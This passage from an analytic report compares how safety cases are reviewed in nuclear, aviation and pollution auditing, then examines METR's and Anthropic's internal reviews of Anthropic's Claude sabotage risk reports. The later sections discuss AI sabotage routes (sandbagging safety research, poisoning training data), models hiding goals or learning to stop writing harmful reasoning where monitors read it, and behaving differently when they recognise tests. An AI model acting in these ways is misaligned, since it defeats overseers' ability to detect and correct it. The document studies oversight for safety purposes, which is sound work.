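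| FDA device panel | FDA | Clinical, engineering and scientific expertise | Conflict-of-interest law, with waivers | No, the FDA decides |

### Standing panels and lead assessors

These rules reflect two ways to bring several kinds of expertise to a safety case. One is a standing panel, such as the American reactor committee, where a fixed group of specialists considers one case after another. The other is a lead assessor who is responsible for the review and calls in specialists for particular questions, much as an ONR project inspector does. Railway assessment bodies can also work this way, with one assessor combining the findings of specialists in signalling, braking and software.

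The main advantage of a standing panel is that its range of expertise doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem first. Its members also see how different developers handle the same hazard, and they can form a common standard over several cases. This may help explain why the fixed group of grant readers was so reliable.

However, a panel can be slow and expensive for a routine case, and its members may have only a few days to read the documents. Its range of expertise can also go out of date. For example, a committee chosen to assess water-cooled reactors may have no one who understands reactors cooled with molten salt. ONR tries to prevent this by asking licensees to periodically review their committee's combined competence.

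A lead assessor can match the effort to the case. If the safety argument depends on one unusual alloy, she can have a metallurgist spend a month on it without involving the other specialists. One person is also clearly responsible for the result, so no specialist can assume that someone else will weigh the findings. However, she must know enough about every field to recognise when she needs help.

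Another risk of dividing the work, Dallas warns, is that two specialists may each assume the other will examine a point on the boundary between their fields. In the cyber example, the machine-learning engineer may see the question of who can retrain the model as a matter of access and leave it to the security specialist, who may see it as a matter of training and leave it to the engineer. Nobody would then check whether a customer can retrain the model to remove its refusals, even though both specialists could do good work on their own parts. Dallas asks inspectors to agree at the start who will cover each boundary.

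British nuclear regulation uses both models. The licensee's committee reviews safety broadly across the site, while the licensee's assessors and ONR's inspectors examine particular cases in depth. ONR expects the committee to consider matters such as staffing, outsourcing and safety culture, which a specialist assessing a pump might never think about. Using both is expensive, but each form of review covers some of the other's weaknesses.

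### What the rules rest on

There seems to be no controlled study showing that standing panels or lead assessors make a nuclear plant, railway or car safer. Such a study would be hard to run because serious accidents are rare and a regulator can't assign dangerous plants at random to two kinds of review. Countries that use different kinds of review also have different equipment, laws and operators, so comparing their accident rates would be a poor way to judge the reviewers.

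DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby, who examined the guidelines, reported in 2015 that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, apart from software that correctly implemented faulty requirements. This record is impressive evidence that the whole process works, but we can't tell from it how much independent reviewers contributed. Rushby also doubts that it is much of a guide to new kinds of system or new methods of assurance.

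The nuclear industry's rules for choosing reviewers are based largely on professional experience. The Safety Directors' Forum's *Independent Oversight Competency Framework* (2025) draws its list of skills from an industry guide, a professional standard and lists that nuclear companies already used. That guide, the Forum's *Independent Oversight Good Practice Guide* (2025), combines advice from companies, regulators, other industries and international bodies. Experienced reactor reviewers have valuable judgement, but if they all learned from the same guidance, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

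ONR warns inspectors that a licensee's compliance with the requirements for a safety committee won't necessarily show how effective the committee is. A company could appoint seven well-qualified people, hold properly attended meetings and send in full minutes, and the members might still miss the most important hazard.

ONR holds companies to a stricter standard when they rely on checking in their own safety cases. If a company claims that having one worker check another makes a task more reliable, ONR expects supporting evidence about the conditions of that task. This guidance covers jobs such as maintenance, not the review of safety cases. But reviewers may also be rushed or trust a colleague's work too much, and the rules for choosing them have no comparable evidence behind them.

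Other rules come from accidents. ONR's *Safety cases* has an appendix on shortcomings in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire in 2006. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes later drew attention to how American regulators delegate their work to manufacturers. An inquiry can show in detail how one review failed, but not how often similar reviews succeed. If 100 companies choose their own reviewers and one has a disaster, the inquiry will examine that company and may never compare it with the other 99.

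The evidence is strongest for the general principle that people who didn't do the work should check it, and weakest for exact numbers. The nuclear rules don't show that seven members are safer than five, or that one independent member is enough. An organisation that copies these numbers should treat them as a starting point and test its own panels, for example by planting faults in old safety cases.

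### What an AI regulator would lack

Most of these arrangements assume that reviewers know what a good safety case for the technology looks like. ONR's inspectors usually judge a case against "relevant good practice", methods that the regulator has already found adequate. Dallas notes that such practice is only a starting point in new circumstances. For a frontier AI model, there may be no accepted method to start from. An inspector could check that a developer tested for sandbagging, but would have no established standard for how much testing is enough.

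Nuclear engineers also avoid much of this difficulty by choosing technology cautiously. Gao and colleagues write that nuclear plants use proven technologies instead of cutting-edge ones, and that the digital systems protecting a reactor are, or should be, far simpler than those in many other industries. They warn that accepted methods can fail after even a small change to a relevant feature. AI developers, by contrast, release their most capable models soon after training them. A reviewer's experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next if the new model can use tools or detect when someone is testing it.

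The pace of review also differs. ONR normally expects a nuclear licensee to review its safety case at least every ten years, and to manage smaller changes in between. In 2026 it opened a consultation on a new edition of its main assessment principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, to replace the 2014 edition. The developer in the cyber example, by contrast, updates its model every month. An AI regulator could not wait for a decade of operating experience before revising its standards, or convene a full panel for each small update. It would need a rule for deciding which changes are large enough to invalidate the previous review.

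Accreditation would be hard to copy for a similar reason. An accreditor can check whether a railway assessor understands brakes because there are recognised methods for analysing them and experienced people to set the standard. It could already check that an AI assessor has qualified staff, keeps good records and manages conflicts of interest, but it would have much more trouble certifying that the assessor's methods reveal what a model can do. If it accredited the assessor anyway, companies and the public might mistake a certificate of good administration for proof of technical skill.

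Even an established regulator can lack expertise when technology changes. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators he was concerned about having the right skills to review advanced reactors. He also expected the agency's faster schedules to become harder to meet when several applications for different technologies arrive at once. The NRC has regulated reactors for half a century, so a new AI regulator would presumably have more trouble with both.

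Only part of the graded scheme in IEC 61508 would carry over to AI. Its principle suits AI well, since a model that could help someone build a weapon needs more independent reviewers than one that sorts customer complaints. Its warning about new and complex technology also suggests that an independent organisation should review frontier models. But the integrity levels are based on permitted failure rates, and no one can yet measure those rates for the severe harms that worry AI regulators. Regulators would have to base the required independence on the worst plausible harm instead, which is cruder but possible with present knowledge.

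An AI regulator could also adopt several rules that do not require a mature technology or accredited assessors. It could approve a panel's terms of reference, check that the members' combined experience covers the whole safety case, and remove any member with an unacceptable conflict of interest. It could require developers to tell it promptly when they reject a panel's advice, and to explain why. These rules would work only if the regulator had the legal power to delay or withdraw a model, and enough technical staff to recognize when a developer's reasons were bad.

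## What happens when the developer chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can get a favourable review without anyone lying. The best evidence that this arrangement matters is an experiment in India, where pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports once factories stopped choosing and paying them. Reviews failed in other ways before two aircraft disasters. An independent adviser approved the safety case for one aircraft without reading it, and the manufacturer's employees did much of the regulator's checking of the other.

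### Four ways to depend on the developer

A reviewer can depend on a developer for her appointment, her pay, the information she sees and permission to publish. Each of these dependencies can distort the list of faults or the verdict in her review, even if she reports exactly what she thinks.

The developer's choice of reviewer matters because even honest reviewers differ in how strict they are. Suppose a safety case is so weak that only one reviewer in four would accept it. A developer that sounds out five reviewers has a 76% chance of finding at least one who would accept it (1 − 0.75⁵). If it hires her, her opinion will be honest, but the developer will have known it in advance. The developer can also influence which faults are found by choosing the reviewer's field, for example by hiring a machine-learning engineer to check a list of threats.

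A reviewer who hopes for more work from the developer has a reason to settle doubtful points in its favour, perhaps without noticing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. The size of the fee also limits how long a reviewer can spend on the case, whatever her motives.

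The developer usually decides which documents the reviewer reads and which staff she meets. In the cyber example, the developer could make its test scores look more convincing by withholding the logs of the model's refusals. Poor access can also make her too harsh. For example, DeepMind's outside reviewers criticised the lack of a hazard log but could not know whether the company kept one internally.

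A developer that decides whether to publish its own review can withhold a rejection. If ten developers each commission a review and three are rejected, the public may see only the seven approvals, and reviewers of later safety cases can't learn from the faults in the other three. A developer that can approve the wording may also soften criticism more subtly, for example by asking the reviewer to replace "the tests do not support this claim" with "further tests would strengthen this claim".

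### The adviser who did not read the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Fuel, most likely from an overflow during mid-air refuelling, had reached a very hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, traced the danger to design decisions made between about 1969 and 1989. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed it in time to save the aircraft.

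The safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Its customer was the project team, so it did not depend on the manufacturer for its appointment or pay. But the project team was responsible for completing the safety case, so the team had an interest in getting QinetiQ's approval.

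Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's summary, which describes how the safety case passed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

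QinetiQ never clarified its role as adviser. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important meeting, asked no intelligent questions at the handover, and later approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read the reports carefully either, and afterwards classed the hot pipe as a "tolerable" risk. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft.

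BAE Systems is a clear example of a developer controlling what a reviewer learns, but QinetiQ could have discovered the unfinished work by opening the reports. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts the cost of the ministry's safety case at £400,000, and a few days of reading would have cost little by comparison. The Nimrod review is therefore weak evidence that a developer's money corrupts reviewers, and much better evidence that a separate company is no safeguard if nobody defines its job or checks that it has done it. The people involved also widely made the mistake of assuming that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

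### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees check, on its behalf, whether designs meet its rules. Manufacturers have far more engineers than the FAA, and those engineers know the designs better. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts the two crashes that followed, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA had handed Boeing responsibility for approving most of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the aircraft met the rules.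 That responsibility eventually included approving MCAS.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a change to an existing system that would operate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore gave it little attention. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further, but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The agency's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

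In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the employees in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. According to AirInsight (2020), the committee also found that Boeing had dismissed or inadequately addressed concerns about MCAS from within the company.

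Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that the committee's Republican members called it "partisan". But the inspector general, who is on neither party's staff, independently found that important FAA specialists lacked information about MCAS. Delegation was not the only problem. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds, and an outside reviewer might have accepted this assumption too.

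Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. It must also do its own check of assumptions about pilots' behaviour before delegating the review of a safety assessment. Supervisors who interfere with these employees' work can face fines, and the employees may speak to the FAA directly.

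The Act reduced Boeing's control over appointments and information, but Boeing still pays the employees who act for the FAA. An expert panel created under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that retaliation remained possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used in layoffs.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

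The Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its polluting factories since 1996 to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the factory and the state regulator. The written rules were strict. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, limited it to 15 factories a year, and could decertify anyone who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories chose and paid their auditors, and often paid them less than it cost to take the measurements.

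Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. Factories in one group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories in the ordinary system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average.

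In the reformed group, staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as judged by these repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges back-checked factories in both groups. In the ordinary system, auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

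| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution in the reformed group. So more honest auditors joining the scheme alone can't explain the improvement.

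About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator punished most severely. The regulator had real power over factories, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of those that later submitted audits.

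The researchers introduced the reforms together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. They give good reasons to think that the reforms depend on one another. Auditors who earn more can still accept bribes if nobody checks their work. If factories choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone checks some of their readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. The researchers also have some evidence, though not from a randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

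The back-checks are the hardest part to copy for a safety case. An inspector can measure a chimney again ten days later and compare the two numbers, but a second reviewer's verdict is only another opinion. A regulator could still check parts of a review by rerunning some of the developer's tests, asking another specialist to re-examine a random sample of claims, or testing the reviewer on planted faults.

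Random checks also work better against habitual leniency than against a single favour. If each report has a 20% chance of a check that would expose a false one, an auditor who files 15 false reports has a 96% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.8¹⁵), compared with 20% for an auditor who files only one. A regulator that receives only a few frontier AI safety cases a year should therefore check every review.

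The effect may be a different size for AI safety cases. The auditors in Gujarat often invented measurements, and most of the factories made textiles. Someone reviewing an AI safety case is probably more likely to give the developer the benefit of the doubt than to fabricate a test. But the experiment gives a strong reason to doubt that certification, rotation and the threat of disqualification are enough, because Gujarat already had all three when auditors were passing most of the factories that broke the limits.

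### What distance costs

Insiders can object that a reviewer with no ties to the developer may also know little about how the system works. People who operate it every day know which alarms the staff ignore and which repairs never last, but they may never have written this down. An outsider who reads only the safety case would then miss it.

Haddon-Cave makes this complaint about British military safety cases in general. The ministry routinely paid outside consultants to write them, some of whom had never visited the type of aircraft concerned. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped write its safety case, and few of them knew it existed. He also cites a railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective".

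This testimony comes from experience, but it concerns outsiders who write safety cases, not those who review them. Haddon-Cave wanted operators and maintainers to have a major part in the writing. In an earlier speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) also called for thorough independence in regulation and auditing. The two recommendations are compatible, because a maintenance engineer can explain where an aircraft leaks fuel while someone who doesn't answer to her manager decides whether it should fly.

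The Boeing case also supports both sides, because insiders are better placed to find faults, but this helps only if they can report them. Employees knew about the slow response in the simulator, which an outsider might never have thought to test, but the specialists who needed this information did not get it.

Suppose an insider notices 60% of the faults in a system but reports only half of those, while an outsider notices 40% and reports them all. The decision-maker learns of 30% of the faults from the insider and 40% from the outsider. If each notices faults independently of the other, together they report 58%. If a confidential line to the regulator lets the insider report 90% of what she notices, she reports 54% of the faults, more than the outsider, and together they report 72%. In this example, protecting the insider raises the pair's total by 14 percentage points, while adding the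 outsider to a protected insider raises the total by 18.

No study seems to have measured how much knowledge reviewers lose as they become more independent. The Gujarat experiment can't settle this, because measuring smoke requires little knowledge of a particular factory. For a complicated system, the lost knowledge could matter much more. That would still be a poor reason to let insiders decide, because a panel can question them without letting their employer choose or reward its members.

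Several arrangements are meant to keep reviewers both independent and well informed. Some standards require more independence as the danger increases, which leaves well-informed colleagues to review minor risks. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants, where they can watch daily work, and moves them to other sites after some years so they don't grow too close to the staff. The British Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod inquiry to regulate military flying independently. Defence Equipment & Support's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published in September 2026, credits the inquiry with lasting improvements in safety but gives no figures.

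A regulator of AI systems could combine parts of these arrangements with the Gujarat reforms.

| Dependence | A way to reduce it | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The regulator assigns reviewers at random from a list of qualified people in each field | There may be very few people on the list |
| Payment | Developers pay into a central pool, which pays reviewers whatever their verdict | Someone has to estimate how much work each case needs |
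| Access to information | Reviewers can demand documents and interview staff without managers present | Staff may stop writing down their doubts |
| Control over publication | Before the review starts, the developer agrees to publish the findings and may remove only specified secrets | Developers may call embarrassing findings secret |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because more auditors wanted to take part than the experiment needed. But so few specialists may understand a new AI model that most of them have worked for its developer or hope to. If only three people can judge a test and two have recently worked for the company, the regulator has to choose between the remaining specialist and someone less expert. It could appoint the independent specialist to judge the test, and question the other two as witnesses without giving them a vote. Contracts between AI developers and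 outside evaluators will need to allow for this, because an evaluator can't question people whom the developer has forbidden to speak.

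## Who reviews AI safety cases: internal teams, outside evaluators and public bodies

Some of the best-documented reviews of AI safety arguments concern the risk reports of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Between August 2025 and April 2026, an internal team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments. METR accepted the company's main conclusion each time, but in the third review it found that Anthropic's own evidence was not enough to support that conclusion.

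### Two reviews of one document

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, meaning harmful action that the model takes of its own accord and that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine ways this could happen, such as quietly doing bad work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models and distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. Its main reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next.

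Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance. Reviewers therefore had to judge whether the description was right, but did not have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic (2025) adds that no decision under its safety policy depended on the report. Reviewers would probably find it harder to agree about a model whose release was in dispute.

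The wording of the conclusion also makes agreement easier. Anthropic says it did not understand the nine routes well enough to agree on a precise probability. Two reviewers can both endorse the conclusion even if one takes "very low" to mean one in 1,000 and the other takes it to mean one in 100,000.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader says that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk, requires internal review. Anthropic's Sam Bowman says in another talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the team had all the information the authors had, checked their facts and analyzed many of the results itself. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion,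 as METR did.

Comparing METR's list of concerns with that of Anthropic's internal reviewers would not show how many faults each missed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) dates the start of the work to 20 August, and Anthropic shared a draft of the internal review shortly afterwards. METR may have taken an objection from that draft, or left one out because the internal team had already made it. The overlap is therefore useless for a capture-recapture estimate, which assumes that the lists were made independently. Anthropic could easily solve this by holding back the internal review until METR has handed in its first list, though METR would then spend some time rediscovering problems that insiders already knew about.

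METR sorted its objections into three levels of severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably affect the conclusion. The final review contains nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. The table shows the significant issues.

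| Anthropic's argument | METR's objection |
|---|---|
| If Opus 4 had deceptive motives, it would have shown signs of them in its written reasoning or elsewhere | The model could have learned in training not to write about such motives |
| The model probably did not distort its test results by recognising that it was in a test | It might recognise a test without any written reasoning |
| Some kinds of sabotage would require complex actions | Anthropic did not explain how it judged the complexity, which depends partly on its own precautions |

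METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. The structure of the argument also helps to explain why METR could accept it. Unlike the argument in the cyber example, it doesn't necessarily fail if one sub-claim is false. To sabotage its developer, a model would usually need a dangerous goal, the ability to hide it and the ability to carry out a complicated plan, so Anthropic's conclusion can hold even if Anthropic is wrong about one of these.

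Suppose a reviewer gives Opus 4 a 5% chance of having such a goal, a 10% chance of being able to hide it and a 10% chance of being able to carry out the plan. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05%. If she accepts METR's objections and raises the chance that it can hide the goal to 60%, the combined chance rises sixfold to 0.3%, which is still small. The increase would probably be larger in practice, because a model that is good at hiding its goals is also likely to be better at complicated plans.

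### Why the list of objections shrank

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, compared with 12 issues in the final version. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the original 23 and had answered others in conversation or in writing. Some of the 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original issues.

METR raised at least 23 issues, and the final version lists 12. The drop is mostly a sign that the review worked, but it makes the published list a poor measure of how many faults METR found. Comparing reviewers, or judging the quality of the developer's first draft, requires the reviewers' first lists.

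METR handled this better in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, lists the issues METR removed: two significant, six minor and one already settled in private correspondence. Six significant and nine minor issues remained.

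A developer can settle a reviewer's objection with a private answer that the public cannot check. METR labelled the issues that Anthropic had resolved in this way, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgement. In one answer, Anthropic said that a test of how well the model could complete hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

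METR's most useful discovery in 2025 came from sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about how the company had trained the model's written reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. METR asked about this training because a model penalised in training for writing about something harmful may learn to stop writing about it without giving up the behaviour.

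Anthropic first replied that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Staff had misunderstood one another, and this came to light only because of METR's questions. Checking the document's logic could not have revealed the mistake, which was in a premise. The internal team had access to the same information as the authors, but apparently that was not enough to reveal it either.

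METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew about an error in the answers, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and employees with something awkward to say may be less willing to come forward.

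### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with Anthropic's argument. It objected that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial tests without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently as a result. It also objected that Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

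METR rated each of Anthropic's four main claims. It agreed with three and marked itself "uncertain" about the other, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in the next review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up work on weapons or on more powerful AI. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), sent to Anthropic on 27 April, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate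 to establish this. METR (2026) says that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on that evidence alone.

Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three people said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

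Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. If one in five of the 16 answers rests on a misunderstanding, checking the five worrying answers would correct about one, leaving four. About two of the other 11 would also be mistaken, but they would go uncorrected. If Anthropic had checked everyone, the number of worrying answers would have risen to about six.

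METR had criticised the survey in March as too weak to catch worrying new abilities reliably. By April it understood the survey much better because Anthropic had shown it the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The summaries gave METR no reason to think that staff had come under strong pressure. They also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's phrase "none of the participants" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

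A more serious fault in the questionnaire was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "less than 50%". Even if all 16 had chosen it, each might have thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, which is not very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. A reviewer who saw only the reported result could easily have missed this problem, because "0 of 16" sounds close to a probability of zero.

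METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model on long programming tasks, and it knew of no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any risky field of science during months of public use. Anthropic had also sent evidence privately, which helped, but METR did not think it was enough without the outside evidence.

A reviewer can reject a safety case and still believe that the system is safe without contradicting herself. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that a model cannot automate research, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks the developer's evidence is twice as likely for a model without this ability as for one with it, so her odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. She also knows that months of public use have shown no sign of the ability, which she thinks is ten times as likely for a model without it, so her odds rise to 80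 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the standard is 95%, the safety case fails because the developer's evidence alone brings her only to 89%, even though she is nearly 99% confident overall that the model lacks the ability.

Reviewers should therefore report separately whether the document supports its conclusion, whether they believe the conclusion, and what else they relied on. METR's ratings cover most of this, with separate columns for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and METR's agreement. A summary that said only "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit whether the document supports its conclusion, which matters most for the next model. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey to assess a much more capable model, METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 would be no reason to trust the result.

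The strength of evidence from public use depends on the danger being assessed. Many people would like a model to do their research for them, so if Opus 4.6 could replace researchers, someone would probably have noticed within a few months. But a model would try to hide sabotage, so a few weeks without a known incident are much weaker evidence against it. METR's reliance on public use is therefore more convincing in the April review than in the March one.

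A developer also can't have this evidence before it releases the model. A regulator that accepted it in place of an adequate safety case would reward companies for releasing models before making the case that they are safe. The evidence could still help decide whether an existing model should stay on the market.

METR's April review also provides unusually direct evidence that a review team lacked some of the expertise it needed. Anthropic had studied only the automation of AI research, assuming that AI would be able to automate this before other dangerous research. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. It did not investigate in depth because it lacked expertise in relevant fields such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was "uncertain" whether studying AI research alone was enough.

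A biosecurity specialist could have examined that assumption by asking which work in her field a model could already do and which still needs a laboratory. The case for adding her is stronger than a general argument for diversity, because the existing reviewers had identified the claim they couldn't check. Reviewers who state the limits of their knowledge help the decision-maker see which questions are still open.

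### Who chooses, pays and edits the reviewers

METR was less dependent on Anthropic than the internal team was, but Anthropic still chose it and controlled much of what it saw.

| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Pay | Anthropic employs its members | No financial relationship, according to Bowman |
| Access | The same information as the authors of the 2025 report | Unredacted sabotage reports and answers to questions |
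| Publication | Anthropic published the 2025 review | Anthropic checked for confidential information and, in 2026, could veto publication |

METR was not paid, so it had one less reason to be lenient, and its published criticism of the staff survey suggests that it felt free to disagree with Anthropic. But Anthropic chose to invite METR and could stop doing so, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Assigning reviewers at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make them less dependent on the company they review.

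Anthropic's power to veto the 2026 reviews was the weakest part of the arrangement, because the company could have withheld an unfavourable one. Anthropic had agreed that METR could say publicly that it was conducting a review, so people might have noticed if none appeared, though they wouldn't have known why. METR describes the veto as part of a pilot process and wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information.

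Anthropic had the power to edit METR's reviews but made no changes to the 2025 or April 2026 ones. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted detail.

Outside reviewers can also tell the public whether a developer has good reasons for keeping part of its argument secret. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it said it had withheld some text from the public version of its sabotage report because the text could help people misuse the model or was commercially sensitive. METR checked all five withheld passages and found that publishing them would have downsides for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, although some information in one passage could be published with little downside. One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property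 contained none, but it was commercially sensitive.

Outside evaluators may be unable to verify the confidential information a company shows them. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The estimate mattered because Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to those models for their record to be reassuring. METR could examine the method but could not directly verify the figures, so it had to assume, as with many other claims, that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

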